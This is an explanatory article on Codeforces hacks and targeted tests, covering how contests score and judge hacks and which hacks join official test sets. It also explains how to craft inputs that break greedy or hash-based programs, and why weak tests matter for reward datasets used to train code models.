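# Hacks and other targeted tests from competitive programming: how they are made, what they catch, and whether reward datasets contain them

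## How contestants break each other's programs on Codeforces

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs in a limited time. Each problem statement describes the input, its constraints (for example, a list of at most 200,000 whole numbers) and the output that the program must print. An automatic judge runs each program on a set of test inputs and accepts it if it prints a correct answer to every one within fixed time and memory limits. Codeforces, a website founded by Mike Mirzayanov, hosts some of the best-known contests, which it calls rounds.

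An accepted program can still be wrong, because the tests cover only a few of the many possible inputs and may not trigger its mistake. Problem authors often fill out their test sets with random tests, which come from a generator that isn't aimed at any particular wrong program. Random tests catch many mistakes, but they can miss one that appears only on an unusual kind of input. A targeted test is an input designed to break a particular wrong program or method.

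Codeforces lets contestants write targeted tests against each other's programs. A contestant reads another person's accepted program, looks for an error, and submits a valid input on which they expect it to fail. An input that does make the program fail is called a hack. TopCoder, an older contest site, had a similar "challenge phase". In the original rules of Codeforces, Mirzayanov asked users to say "hack" instead of "challenge", partly because "challenge" translates badly into Russian.

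Hacks are now also used to test programs written by language models, which can pass their tests and still be wrong. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, collected 288,617 hacks from the site for this purpose. Developers train code-writing models on reward datasets, which are sets of problems with tests whose verdicts provide the training signal. Whether those datasets contain tests that catch errors as well as hacks do depends first on what the site does with a hack after a contestant finds it.

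### One program, from pretests to system tests

Codeforces gives each contestant a rating that changes with their results, and sorts rounds into divisions by rating. A Division 2 round, for example, affects the ratings only of contestants rated below 2100. The problems in a round are labeled with letters, and A is usually the easiest.

Suppose that Ana submits a program for problem B ten minutes into a two-hour Division 2 round. The judge runs it at once on the pretests, the smaller set of tests in use during the contest. It passes, and Ana gets a provisional score. djm03178, a contestant who wrote a guide to the scoring in August 2024, gives the formula:

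score = max(0.3x, x − ⌊120xt / (250d)⌋ − 50w)

Here x is the problem's initial value, t is the minute of submission, d is the length of the round in minutes, and w is the number of earlier wrong submissions. If problem B starts at 1,000 points, Ana has 1,000 − 40 = 960.

Ben is in the same room. Under the formal rules that MikeMirzayanov posted, the system splits contestants at random into rooms of about 40 people. Ben's program for B has passed the pretests too, and he locks the problem, which means he can no longer resubmit but can read his roommates' programs for B. He may retype Ana's code and run it on his own machine, but he may not use software to copy it. He sees that she adds up large numbers in a variable too small to hold the total, so he writes an input full of the largest values the statement permits. He can type the input by hand or send a generator, a program that prints it.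 The generator must print the same input every time, so he can't seed it from the clock.

If Ana's program fails on the input, Ben gains 100 points. If it passes, he loses 50. If Ben's chance of being right is p, he gains points on average when 100p − 50(1 − p) > 0, which means p must be above one third. When the original rules came out, one commenter defended the penalty as a way to stop people from submitting large numbers of guesses.

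A successful hack removes Ana's 960 points. If she has not locked B, she can fix her program and resubmit it, and the judge runs the new version on the pretests plus Ben's input, which she cannot see. If she submits a correct version at minute 40, she scores 1,000 − 160 − 50 = 790, which is 170 points fewer than before the hack. If she had locked B, she could not resubmit and would lose all 960.

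When the contest ends, the judge takes each contestant's last surviving program for each problem and runs it on the full set of tests, called the system tests. Programs that pass keep their points, and the others score nothing.

Hacking was worthwhile because pretests covered less than system tests. In the original design, a problem had two to ten pretests, which typically left out the largest inputs and the corner cases. That gap has mostly closed. Um_nik, a leading contestant, wrote in August 2024 that the coordinator of a Division 2 round he was preparing had told him to make the pretests the same as the system tests for every problem. Radewoosh, also a leading contestant, complained in May 2026 that this seemed to be the norm and that the site had never announced it, which favours people who guess it or have friends on the staff.

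Um_nik wanted to abolish hacking during rounds. He felt, based on what he called "exactly zero research", that 99% of these hacks occur when the problem setters have overlooked a popular wrong approach. About fifteen programs in each room then share one bug, and someone collects about 1,500 points that have little to do with solving problems. djm03178 proposed something similar, adding that cheaters use the hacking window to read other people's programs and share them. One commenter under Um_nik's post described a different experience, saying that most of their own recent hacks had hit either bizarre, cobbled-together programs or plainly slow ones, which can pass the pretests because an easy problem may have only one pretest of the largest size. Another commenter missed having weak pretests, because they forced contestants to check their reasoning before submitting. A reply, apparently from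 the site's staff, promised changes soon.

### How the judge decides

Ben's claim that Ana's program is wrong goes through three programs, all of which the problem's authors normally supply.

The validator first checks Ben's input against the constraints in the statement. If the list is too long or a number is out of range, the verdict is "Invalid input" and Ben neither gains nor loses points. If the input is valid, the reference solution, a program that the problem setters trust to be correct, computes the expected output. The judge then runs Ana's program on the same input. If it crashes or exceeds the time or memory limit, Ben's hack succeeds. Otherwise, the checker decides whether her output is acceptable. For many problems it simply compares her output with the reference output, but some problems have many right answers (any shortest route through a maze, for instance), so the checker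 has to test whether Ana's answer is one of them.

Any of these programs can be wrong. In Round 891, a Division 3 round, the validator for one problem evidently accepted an illegal value. According to a commenter in I_am_Polish_Girl's thread, the organizers had to remove the tests containing it, cancel the hacks that relied on it and rejudge every submission.

A faulty reference solution is harder to deal with, because the judge has nothing better to compare it with. When the site opened hacking after contests in 2019, users asked how anyone could show that the authors' program was wrong if that program produced the expected output. The reply in the thread was that the system treats the authors' program as correct. If several of their programs disagree, or one of them crashes, the attempt ends in a system failure and a person has to look into it. This is probably what "Unexpected verdict"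 meant when jackylova_fan_fan_fan received it for a generated input of 200,000 numbers. A commenter suggested that the input had broken Codeforces' own code instead of the target's.

Chance can also affect whether a hack succeeds when it targets the time limit. In Educational Round 92, silentfox's program was hacked because it ran too long on the hacker's input. When that input was later added to the problem's tests, the same program passed it, as did other people's programs that used the same approach. Exceeding the limit by a few milliseconds is weaker evidence of an error than a wrong answer on a valid input, because the machine may just have been busy.

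### Open hacking and uphacks

Educational rounds, and the Division 3 and 4 rounds for less experienced contestants, have no rooms and no hacking during the contest. Instead, for 12 hours afterwards, anyone, including people who did not take part, may try to hack any accepted program as often as they like, without gaining or losing points. They may also copy the program and run it on their own computers. The organizers are then supposed to add the successful hacks to the tests and rejudge all accepted programs, so these hacks do change the standings. The 12-hour period is still in use. awoo (2025) announced it for an Educational round on December 29, 2025, and InternetOlympiads and chromate00 (2026) announced it for a Division 3 round the following February.

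An uphack is a hack made after a contest ends, when the results can no longer change. MikeMirzayanov introduced uphacks in 2019. Until then, people who noticed a missing test had to ask for it in the comments, and an author or coordinator would add it by hand. With uphacks, Division 1 contestants could attack any program from almost any contest for a week after it ended, and the system would automatically add each successful input to the problem's tests.

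Suppose Ana's repaired program passes the system tests but contains a second mistake, which a strong contestant finds three days later. Ana gets a private message, but her verdict stays "Accepted" and her score doesn't change. Anyone who submits to problem B from then on must also pass the new test. If an uphack breaks a solution that was submitted only for practice, its verdict changes to "Hacked".

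The separation between uphacks and system tests has failed at least once. After Round 702, galen_colin found that one of his programs had changed from accepted to too slow three days after the contest. This cost him first place, though only unofficially, since the round did not count for him. The organizer replied that he had started the system tests late, after uphacking had begun automatically at the end of the 12-hour open hacking period, so the tests included some uphacks. He apologised but declined to undo the change because restoring the programs, tests and ratings would take too much work.

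The written rules for uphacks seem to have changed little since 2019. The 2024 guide by djm03178 restricts them to Candidate Masters and above, which means a rating of at least 1900, about where Division 1 begins. juruoA, a contestant rated well above that threshold, could not find a button to submit an input that broke an accepted program on a problem more than a year old. Another user checked some older contests and confirmed that the window is still short. It closes after one week, and a problem's tests then stay frozen unless Mirzayanov or the problem's authors step in. yet_another_EmptySoulist ran into the same limit with an old problem whose tests, by his account, a wrong algorithm can pass.

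Around December 2025, namespace_std complained that most Division 2 rounds now disable hacks on problems A to D, and that this disables uphacks on them too. As evidence, he described a program in which he had stored values in 32-bit integers where the problem needed 64-bit ones. He noticed the mistake as soon as he submitted, but the program passed every test. He asked the site to reopen these problems to uphacks so that the tests people practise on could improve. The practice continued. On the day of a Division 2 round in April 2026, wakanda-forever (2026), in *Codeforces Round 1096 (Div. 2)*, added a line to the announcement disabling hacks on A to E, five of the seven problems. If namespace_std is right that disabling hacks also disables uphacks, outsiders can no longer repair the tests for the problems that most people attempt.

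### Which hacks join the tests

Under the formal rules, the input from a successful hack during a standard round is added to the hacked contestant's pretests, but the rules don't guarantee that it is added to anyone else's. Contestants commonly believe that every successful hack becomes a test for everybody, and Amit__k got that answer when he asked.

Organizers add some hacks to the tests and leave out others. In 2021 user14767553 attacked slow programs on a problem called Box Fitting, then found that a series of successful hacks, including his own, was missing from the tests. In *Codeforces Round 996's System Test has something wrong*, ShirayukiNoa (January 2025) pointed to a program that had passed the system tests even though his hack from the contest would break it. Sixteen months later, no organizer had replied in the thread.

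The fullest account is from djm03178, also in January 2025. About 30 people had hacked programs for problem B of a combined Division 1 and 2 round. The problem had 10 pretests and 23 system tests, so many of the hackers could not have had an input added to the tests. He had made four different hacks, each a file of 1,000 small cases, and only one was included, as test 18. Most of the programs that failed did so on test 11, but about 300 others passed it and failed on test 18. He could not tell how many more programs the omitted hacks would have caught. He also looked for a rule that guaranteed a hack's inclusion and found none.

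The one clear correction came in August 2025. djm03178 (2025) reported in *Hack tests not added for system testing* that organizers had left six hacks out of the system tests and added them about three minutes after system testing ended, so they applied only to practice submissions. He expected a few hundred contest programs to fail on them and asked for a rejudge. Someone replied that this was "Fixed" and promised new ratings.

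Organizers have a practical reason to be selective about which hacks they add, because every added test lengthens the rejudging of thousands of programs. *Some concerning trends related to system test duration*, a post by a Codeforces user, put the system testing of one Division 3 round at around two hours and suggested that organizers stop adding a hundred hacks that all exploit the same weakness. djm03178's solution is to combine many small cases in one test file, as organizers had already done with a large number of hacks for a problem in an earlier round.

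Even the automatic route misses some hacks. A user commenting on the 2019 announcement noticed that the problem's later tests included uphacks from Round 855 but not hacks from its open phase, and that in Round 859 the uphacks were missing too. The quick repair in August 2025 suggests that organizers regard leaving out all of a problem's hacks as a mistake. Choosing a few from many similar hacks looks more like ordinary practice, though nobody on the staff seems to have written this down. Either way, a copy of a problem's official tests is an incomplete record of the hacks found against it.

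### Planted errors

The rules of a standard round encourage contestants to look for real errors in each other's programs. Ben cannot choose who shares his room, he loses points for failed hacks, and he cannot resubmit his own solution after locking the problem, so his surest way to earn 100 points from a hack is to understand another contestant's program better than its author did.

The same reward also gives contestants a reason to attack programs they already know are wrong. A contestant can plant an error in a program, submit it from a second account or through a friend, and then hack it. Random rooms make this harder in a standard round. The open phase has no rooms and awards no points, but the site has published a table of the most successful hackers, which was evidently enough of an incentive. vovuh's announcement of a Division 3 round warned that people who submit wrong programs on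 purpose and then hack them would not appear in that table.

Mirzayanov had the same worry about uphacks. He forbade attacks on programs with intentional mistakes, and he did not open uphacks to everyone because of the risk of bad behaviour. When commenters asked for a hack count on user profiles, another user objected that it would encourage more bait and load the problems with useless tests. Such tests would indeed be nearly useless. If a program is written to fail only when the first number is 48,213, an input that starts with that number will break it, but that input is not especially likely to expose a genuine mistake.

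### A test suite as a classifier

One way to compare test suites is to treat each as a classifier that labels a program correct if it passes every test and wrong otherwise. Suppose a problem has 1,000 submitted programs, of which 400 are truly correct.

| | Correct programs | Wrong programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all tests | 392 | 60 | 452 |
| Fail at least one test | 8 | 540 | 548 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

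Precision is the share of passing programs that are correct (here 392/452, or about 87%). Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of correct programs that pass (392/400, or 98%). The true negative rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests reject (540/600, or 90%). The 60 wrong programs that pass are false positives. Some writers on software testing, including Hort and Moonen, treat finding a fault as the positive result, so they call these programs false negatives.

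Adding one good hack that breaks 40 of the 60 wrong programs that had passed raises the true negative rate to 580/600, or about 97%, and precision to 392/412, or about 95%, and leaves recall unchanged. A bad hack lowers recall. An illegal input that gets past the validator, like the one in Round 891, can make correct programs fail, and so can a checker that rejects a valid answer.

Precision also depends on how many of the programs are correct. If the problem is hard and only 50 of the 1,000 programs are correct, tests with the same 98% recall and 90% true negative rate will pass 49 correct programs and 95 wrong ones, so precision drops to 34%.

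In reinforcement learning for code, a model writes many programs for a problem, and the judge runs them on the tests. Each program earns a reward, commonly 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it does not. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the rewarded ones, so a false positive, an incorrect program that passes every test, is reinforced as strongly as a correct program.

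## Finding an input that breaks a greedy rule or a missed case

Ben broke Ana's program by noticing that one of her variables was too small and writing an input that overfilled it. The same approach works on many other errors, and it has five steps:

1. Read the program and work out what it actually computes.
2. Write down what must be true of the input for that to be the right answer, such as "no two intervals touch" or "the total fits in 32 bits".
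3. Choose one of these assumptions and negate it.
4. Find a small valid input that breaks the assumption and changes the answer.
5. If the error appears only on large inputs, enlarge the input.

Hackers usually do this by hand, though language models can now attempt it too. Step 4 tends to be the hardest, because a program can still print the right answer when an input breaks one of its assumptions. So it helps to work out the correct answer before submitting the input.

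Greedy rules are a common target. A greedy program builds its answer one choice at a time, takes whatever looks best at that moment, and never revises an earlier choice. This is correct for some problems, and it is quick to write, so contestants often submit a greedy program without proving that it works.

### Coins of 1, 3 and 4

A greedy program for paying an amount with as few coins as possible keeps taking the largest coin that fits. This is correct only if some best payment always includes that coin. To break the program, a hacker looks for an amount that a few smaller coins can pay exactly, but for which taking the largest coin leaves a remainder that needs several more. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, one such amount is 6. The greedy program pays it with 4, 1 and 1, but two 3s are enough.

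*Optimal Bounds for the Change-Making Problem* (Kozen and Zaks, 1991) uses this example and proves bounds on the smallest amount for which the greedy rule fails. If the rule fails for a set of coins that includes a 1, that amount is greater than the third-smallest coin plus one and less than the sum of the two largest coins. In this example the bounds are 5 and 7, so 6 is the only candidate. For coins of 1, 2, 4, 8, 10 and 16, the bounds leave 20 amounts to check, compared with 385 under an earlier theorem.

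The search doesn't need a reference solution. Let g(x) be the number of coins the greedy program uses for amount x. If g(x) > g(x − c) + 1 for some coin c, the program is wrong on x, because using c first and then continuing greedily takes fewer coins. For example, g(6) = 3 and g(3) = 1, so starting with a 3 saves a coin. Kozen and Zaks show that the smallest failing amount always satisfies this inequality for some c, so a search that finds nothing between the bounds proves the greedy rule correct for those coins. Most contest problems have no such theorem, so a search that finds no failure is only evidence that the rule is correct.

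Random tests would catch this error easily if they used these coins. The program fails on 6, 10, 14 and every fourth amount after that, so ten large random amounts have only about a 6% chance of all missing it. The choice of coins matters more than the choice of amounts. Kozen and Zaks note that the greedy rule is always right for American coins of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100, so a tester who used only those coins would never find the error.

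A hacker can also make the gap much larger. With coins of 1, k and k + 1, the amount 2k needs two coins, but the greedy program uses k. A hacker would need a gap like this if the checker accepted answers close to the best.

### Reasoning or searching

A hacker who suspects a program is wrong but can't find the bug can use a computer to search for an input that breaks it. This takes a generator of tiny inputs and a brute-force solution, which tries every possible answer. Brute force is far too slow for full-sized inputs, but it is easy to get right and fast enough for a list of five numbers. The computer runs the suspect program and the brute-force solution on one input after another until their outputs differ. It can even try every list of five whole numbers from 1 to 5, since there are only 3,125 of them.

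Software testers have built tools on the same idea, including two for Haskell that Runciman, Naylor and Lindblad present in *SmallCheck and Lazy SmallCheck*. SmallCheck tests a program on every input up to a chosen depth. The rationale, according to its documentation on Stackage, is that a program that fails at all almost always fails in some simple case.

Several accepted programs on Codeforces fit that description. One was written for a problem in Round 664 that gives two lists of numbers. The program pairs each number in the first list with one from the second and takes their bitwise AND, which keeps only the powers of two that both numbers contain. It then combines the results with a bitwise OR, which keeps every power of two that appears in any of them. The goal is to make the final number as small as possible. According to *Weak test cases for the problem C of Codeforces Round 664*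 (2020), an uphack broke an accepted program with the lists 3, 10, 128 and 130, 137. The program printed 131, but the answer is 130.

Picking the smallest AND for each number separately produces this mistake. 3 AND 130 is 2, and 3 AND 137 is 1, so the greedy rule takes 1. For 10 it takes 2, and for 128 both choices give 128. The OR of 1, 2 and 128 is 131. Taking 2 for the first number instead lowers the OR to 130, because the 2 chosen for 10 already sets that bit. Another contestant's accepted program gave the same wrong output.

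The inputs in other reports are just as short. Marco_L_T was surprised when a hill-climbing program, which starts from some answer and keeps making small improvements, passed every test for a hard Division 1 problem. Another user broke it with the four numbers 2, 0, 1111111 and 2222222. Mahfuz2411 found an accepted program that neither the pretests nor anyone's hacks had caught, but that failed on a case written as 4, 1, −2, 2. These reports probably overstate how often short inputs are enough to break a program, since people look for small counterexamples first and seldom write about the errors they fail to find.

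Reasoning is better than search when the hacker can already see the flaw, or has only a few minutes left in a contest. It is also better when the flaw appears only with long inputs or large values, because a search over lists of five small numbers will never make a 32-bit total overflow.

### Intervals that touch

Even a tiny input has to be of the right kind to expose a bug, and how often a generator produces that kind depends on the range it draws numbers from. Suppose the task is to choose as many meetings as possible from a list so that no two overlap, and a meeting may start when another ends. A greedy program can solve this correctly by going through the meetings in order of end time and taking each one that starts at or after the end of the last one it took.

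A contestant who writes "after" instead of "at or after" misses the case where one meeting starts exactly when another ends. If one meeting runs from 1 to 2 and another from 2 to 3, the correct answer is two, but the program prints one.

A random test can easily miss this. Suppose a generator makes each interval by drawing two different whole numbers from 1 to N and using the smaller as the start. For any two intervals A and B, the chance that A ends where B starts is about 2/(3N). Ten intervals give 90 ordered pairs, so if N is a billion, the chance that at least one pair touches is about six in a hundred million. Running a hundred such tests raises that chance to only about six in a million.

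If N is 10, the chance that at least two of the ten intervals touch is above 95%. Not every such input breaks the program, because the program may still find a different selection of the same size. With only two intervals, 240 of the 2,025 ordered pairs touch, and each of these changes the answer from two to one. A random two-interval case therefore has about a 12% chance of exposing the error, and the chance that a hundred such cases all miss it is about three in a million.

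Narrowing the range of endpoints works better than making the test larger. With 200,000 intervals and endpoints up to a billion, about 27 pairs touch on average. But the best selection contains only about 500 intervals, so a touching pair seldom affects the answer.

A targeted test can therefore be a single crafted input, like the two meetings above, or a random input from a better-chosen distribution. Someone who draws endpoints from 1 to 10 to make them coincide is targeting a particular mistake, even though the computer picks the numbers. The same small range will also catch that mistake if someone uses it only out of habit. Many wrong greedy rules fail on small random inputs in this way, so a reward dataset could reject a good share of them without containing any hacks, if its generators produce small inputs with many repeated values.

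### Thirty-six hacks on one problem

Codeforces problem 2074D is a case where the error appears only with large inputs. The task, reproduced in Luogu's *CF2074D Counting Points*, is to count the points with whole-number coordinates that lie in or on at least one of a set of circles centred on a horizontal axis. The radii are whole numbers that add up to at most 200,000 over all the cases in a test file. A program can go through each circle column by column, use a square root to find how high the circle reaches there, and keep the greatest height for each column.

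*I somehow hacked 36 times* (thespace, 2025), posted in March 2025, describes breaking 36 programs for this problem, after which the site allowed no more. The programs had either counted inaccurately or failed to use a 64-bit type. An ordinary 32-bit integer goes up to 2,147,483,647, and a larger result typically wraps round to a wrong value.

thespace published three input files. The table gives the approximate number of points for each case in them, calculated from the areas of the circles.

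| File | Circles in the case | Largest radius squared | Points to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two of radius 50,000, far apart | 2.5 billion | 15.7 billion |
| A | One of radius 50,000 | 2.5 billion | 7.9 billion |
| A | Two of radius 25,000, far apart | 0.625 billion | 3.9 billion |
| B | Two of radius 50,000, far apart | 2.5 billion | 15.7 billion |
| B | One of radius 100,000 | 10 billion | 31.4 billion |
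| C | Two of radius 100,000, overlapping | 10 billion | 50.5 billion |

Each file uses the whole allowance of 200,000 on very few circles. A program that squares the radius in 32 bits overflows once the radius reaches 46,341, so a radius of 50,000 is enough to break it. The case with two circles of radius 25,000 isolates a different mistake. Each circle's squared radius and count (about 1.96 billion) fit in 32 bits, but the sum of the two counts doesn't. This case adds little to the hack, since a program with a 32-bit total would already fail on the larger circles in the same file.

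In file C, each circle passes through the other's centre. A program that counted the points in each circle and added the totals would count about 12.3 billion points twice. But such a program could hardly have reached the hacking stage, because the examples in the statement already include overlapping circles. Large circles can also expose inaccurate square roots, which may be what thespace meant by inaccurate counting. One column away from the centre of a circle of radius 100,000, the program must calculate the square root of 9,999,999,999 and round it down to 99,999. A single-precision floating-point number cannot hold that many digits, so the value is stored as 10 billion, the root comes out as 100,000, and the program counts two points too many.

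A generator that made every input as big as possible could miss all of this. The largest permitted number of circles is 200,000, which forces every radius to be 1. Even if a test splits the allowed sum of radii equally among only 59 separate circles, the total still fits in 32 bits. The inputs that cause failures have large radii and therefore few circles, because the sum of the radii is limited.

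Large numbers alone may not expose a 32-bit error either. The accepted program that namespace_std complained about used too small a type for the keys of a lookup table. If a program uses such keys only to look things up, they can wrap around and the program will still find the right entry. It fails when two different keys differ by a multiple of 4,294,967,296 and therefore share an entry, so a hacker would have to build an input that contains such a pair.

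Another way to enlarge an input is to repeat a case. *A hack for Problem C* (Leeisateam, 2021) does this for a problem in Educational Round 120. Its generator prints 10,000 copies of a case with a list of one number, 1,000,000,000, and a target of 1. The only sensible move is to keep subtracting one, but slow programs spent time on alternatives that could not help. The repeated case pushed at least three programs over the time limit.

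### A greedy rule that passed more than 60 tests

Some wrong greedy rules pass the official tests because those tests rarely contain the structure that would expose the error. *Weak testcases in Codeforces Round 1048 Div2E1/Div1C1 and Div2E2/Div1C2* (shailesh_2004, 2025) reports a greedy program that passed both the easy and hard versions of a problem about trees, each with more than 60 tests, but failed on a tree with 19 vertices.

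The problem gives a tree and a number k. The program must label k vertices 0 and the rest 1. A leaf is a vertex with nothing below it, and its name is the sequence of labels from the root down to it. The aim is to maximize the length of the longest sequence that appears in every name in order, possibly with gaps.

This sequence can't be longer than the shortest name. If every leaf is at the same depth d, a length of d requires all the names to be identical, so all the vertices on each level must share a label. The official editorial, Codeforces' *2139A — Maple and Multiplication*, explains that this is possible only if the sizes of some levels add up to exactly k. Otherwise the answer is d − 1.

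In the hack, the levels have 1, 4, 4, 5 and 5 vertices, and k is 8. The two levels of 4 use up the eight 0s, and the other levels use up the eleven 1s, so the answer is 5. The hacked program printed 4. A simple greedy rule that gives the same wrong answer is to start with the largest level and always use whichever label has more copies left:

- The first level of 5 takes 1s, which leaves eight 0s and six 1s.
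- The other level of 5 takes 0s, which leaves three 0s and six 1s.
- A level of 4 takes 1s, which leaves three 0s and two 1s.
- The remaining level of 4 cannot take either label.

The greedy rule relies on the assumption that using the more plentiful label never blocks a later level. To disprove it, the hacker needs level sizes that add up to k in a way the greedy rule doesn't find.

Random trees seldom test this assumption. If a generator attaches each new vertex to a random earlier one, some leaf usually ends up close to the root. Only the levels down to that leaf need a single label each, and the vertices below can take any remaining labels, so the greedy rule has few constraints to satisfy. That may be why the program passed so many tests. A generator that put every leaf at the same depth would be much more likely to make it fail.

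An exhaustive search would also find a failing input. The rule above fails on a tree with levels of 1, 3, 3 and 4 vertices and k = 6. That tree has only 11 vertices. There are about 3.6 million ways to build a tree of that size by attaching each new vertex to an earlier one, and a computer can try them all with every value of k. The organizers added shailesh_2004's tree to the problem as test 68.

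Ambug_Pls_Debug reported another miss, which may be due to how the tests were generated. An accepted program answered "Yes" instead of "No" when given the lists 3, 4, 5, 3 and 3, 1, 8, 3. In both lists the outer two numbers add up to 6 and the inner two add up to 9, but the inner pairs are different. The program had apparently treated pairs with equal sums as equal pairs. A commenter built more failing inputs the same way and guessed that the official tests came from permutations. Two unrelated random lists would rarely have the same pair sums, so a hacker has to choose the sums first and then find different numbers that produce them.

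## Building strings that defeat hash comparison

The greedy programs above fail because their rules are wrong. A program with a correct method can also print a wrong answer if it compares hashes, which are short numbers computed from strings, instead of the strings themselves. When two different strings have the same hash, the program treats them as equal. An anti-hash test is a targeted test that contains such strings.

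### Polynomial hashing

Suppose a problem gives a string of 200,000 letters and asks 100,000 times whether two pieces of it are the same. Comparing the pieces letter by letter could take billions of steps. Contestants therefore often compute a number from each piece, its hash, and compare the hashes. They usually use the polynomial hash, which CP-Algorithms' *String Hashing*, an online tutorial, defines as:

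H(s) = (s₀ + s₁b + s₂b² + … + sₙ₋₁bⁿ⁻¹) mod M

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the letters written as numbers, b is the base, M is the modulus, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. If A is 0, B is 1 and C is 2, then with base 31 and modulus 1009 the string CAB has the hash 2 + 0 × 31 + 1 × 31² = 963.

The formula is popular because, after one pass through a string, a program can compare any two of its substrings in a few operations. Pachocki and Radoszewski (2013) explain the method in *Where to Use and How not to Use Polynomial String Hashing*. The program works backwards through the string and stores hᵢ = sᵢ + b·hᵢ₊₁ at each position. The substring from position i to position j then has the hash hᵢ − b^(j−i+1)·hⱼ₊₁, again taken mod M. Other methods can do the same job, but they take longer to write. For Prefixuffix, a task from the Polish Olympiad in Informatics, the official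 solution is fast but "really tricky", and a solution with hashing was much simpler to find.

Equal strings always have equal hashes, but different strings sometimes have the same hash too, which is called a collision. Collisions must exist, since there are about eight billion strings of seven capital letters and only about a billion hash values when M is near 10^9. A program could compare the strings letter by letter whenever their hashes match, but that can make it slow again, so most contestants skip the check and accept the risk.

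A careless choice of constants makes collisions trivial to find. If the base is smaller than the alphabet, some two-letter strings collide. With base 10 and letters numbered from A = 0, AB gives 0 + 10 and KA gives 10 + 0.

### Thue–Morse strings

Many contestants store the hash in an unsigned 64-bit integer instead of choosing a modulus. The integer wraps round to zero when it reaches 2^64, so every calculation is automatically modulo 2^64. This is easy to write, and it is fast because the program avoids the slow remainder operation, but it allows an attack that works for every odd base.

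The attack uses the Thue–Morse string. Start with A and repeatedly append the complement of what is there so far, swapping A and B:

A, AB, ABBA, ABBABAAB, …

Call one of these strings T, its complement T′ and their length L. The next string is TT′ and its complement is T′T. Leaving out the modulus for now, their hashes are:

H(TT′) = H(T) + b^L · H(T′)

H(T′T) = H(T′) + b^L · H(T)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (b^L − 1)(H(T′) − H(T)). Each doubling therefore multiplies the difference between a string and its complement by b^L − 1, apart from the sign. The difference between A and B is 1, so after k doublings it is

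(b − 1)(b² − 1)(b⁴ − 1) … (b^(2^(k−1)) − 1)

With base 3, for example, ABBA gives 3 + 9 = 12 and BAAB gives 1 + 27 = 28. The difference is 16, which is (3 − 1)(9 − 1).

The two strings collide modulo 2^64 if this product is divisible by 2^64. If b is odd, b − 1 is even and contributes at least one factor of two. The next term, b² − 1, equals (b − 1)(b + 1), a product of two consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so b² − 1 is a multiple of 8 and contributes at least three factors of two. Each later term is the previous one times an even number, as in b⁴ − 1 = (b² − 1)(b² + 1), so it contributes at least one more factor of two than the previous term.

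| Newest factor | Twos it contributes, at least | Total so far | Length of each string |
|---|---|---|---|
| b − 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b² − 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| b⁴ − 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| b^8 − 1 | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| b^16 − 1 | 6 | 19 | 32 |
| b^32 − 1 | 7 | 26 | 64 |
| b^64 − 1 | 8 | 34 | 128 |
| b^128 − 1 | 9 | 43 | 256 |
| b^256 − 1 | 10 | 53 | 512 |
| b^512 − 1 | 11 | 64 | 1,024 |

So a length of 1,024 is enough for every odd base. Pachocki and Radoszewski counted one factor of two fewer from the second row onwards and got 2,048. dacin21, who wrote a guide to attacking and defending hashes in 2018, pointed out that b² − 1 is always a multiple of 8, which halves that length. For 32-bit arithmetic, 128 letters are enough, according to the table.

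Even bases need a different test. When b is even, every factor in the product is odd, so a Thue–Morse string and its complement never collide. However, b^64 is a multiple of 2^64, so every letter after the first 64 is multiplied by zero. Some programs give the highest power to the first letter instead of the last, so only the last 64 letters affect the hash. A hacker can make both kinds of program fail with two 129-letter strings that differ only in the middle letter and have 64 As on each side of it.

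Choosing the base at random does not help, because one file containing both pairs has a collision for every base. Checking a few random positions whenever two hashes match would catch a plain Thue–Morse string and its complement, which differ at every position. Pachocki and Radoszewski make this check unreliable by spreading the letters out with long runs of padding, the same in both strings. Adding 99 As after each letter has the same effect as replacing b with b^100, which is still odd, so the strings still collide. They now differ at only one position in a hundred, so a program that checks ten random positions has about a 10% chance of finding a difference.

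The Codeforces user Zlobober published the attack in 2012 and tried it on the programs of two winners of an early Codeforces round. On a Thue–Morse string of 2,048 letters, Vlad Epifanov's program, which used no hashing, printed the correct answer, 6, while Petr Mitrichev's, which hashed modulo 2^64, printed 8. On a string of about a million letters, Epifanov's program printed 11 and Mitrichev's printed 2,055.

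The test itself was older. Zlobober traced it to a 2003 school contest in St. Petersburg. The problem was later reused for training, and many generations of students, including Zlobober, failed its test 27 whatever base they chose, and nobody could tell him why. The Polish organizers seem to have found the same pattern independently. When a commenter noted that the tests for Prefixuffix contained such a case, someone who had evidently co-written the 2013 paper replied that they had found it "by accident" during the olympiad and had submitted a short paper about it.

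Some contestants have tried to keep the fast arithmetic and change the formula. In 2016 a commenter under Zlobober's post replaced the base with a two-by-two matrix and invited others to break the hash. Another commenter broke it two years later with strings of 6,144 letters. The cube of the matrix behaves enough like an odd number for the argument above to work, so the commenter only had to put the Thue–Morse letters at every third position and fill the gaps with As. After some discussion of larger matrices, a third commenter recommended using "one or more large primes".

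When M is prime, the product above is a multiple of M only if one of its factors is. For the prime M = 10^9 + 7, this happens only with bases 1 and M − 1, because M − 1 is twice a prime. Nobody has a reason to use either base, so the Thue–Morse string is harmless against this modulus.

### The birthday attack

A prime modulus near 10^9 has a different weakness, which can make a program fail even when nobody is trying to hack it. larush used base 31 and modulus 10^9 + 9, as he had learned from CP-Algorithms. His program kept failing on a problem that required comparing up to 200,000 hashes with one another.

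A set of 200,000 distinct strings contains 200,000 × 199,999 / 2 pairs, or about 20 billion. If the hashes are spread evenly over a billion values, each pair has a one-in-a-billion chance of colliding, so about 20 pairs collide on average. The chance that none do is about e^(−20), or two in a billion. This is the birthday paradox, named after the fact that two people in a group of only 23 probably share a birthday. For a modulus near 10^9, about 38,000 strings are enough for an even chance of a collision.

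The number of comparisons matters more than the number of strings. In a reply under his post, Zlobober considered a program that compares 100,000 given pairs of unequal substrings. It has only about a one in 10,000 chance of a collision on each test, so it has about a 99% chance of passing 100 such tests. Pachocki and Radoszewski make the same distinction. A program that looks for the longest repeated substring is exposed to the birthday paradox because it searches for any two equal hashes among all substrings of a given length. The problem doesn't arise when a program only decides which of two given substrings comes first alphabetically. Contestants can miss the difference because putting hashes into a sorted list or a set effectively compares every hash with every other, even though no line of the program does so explicitly.

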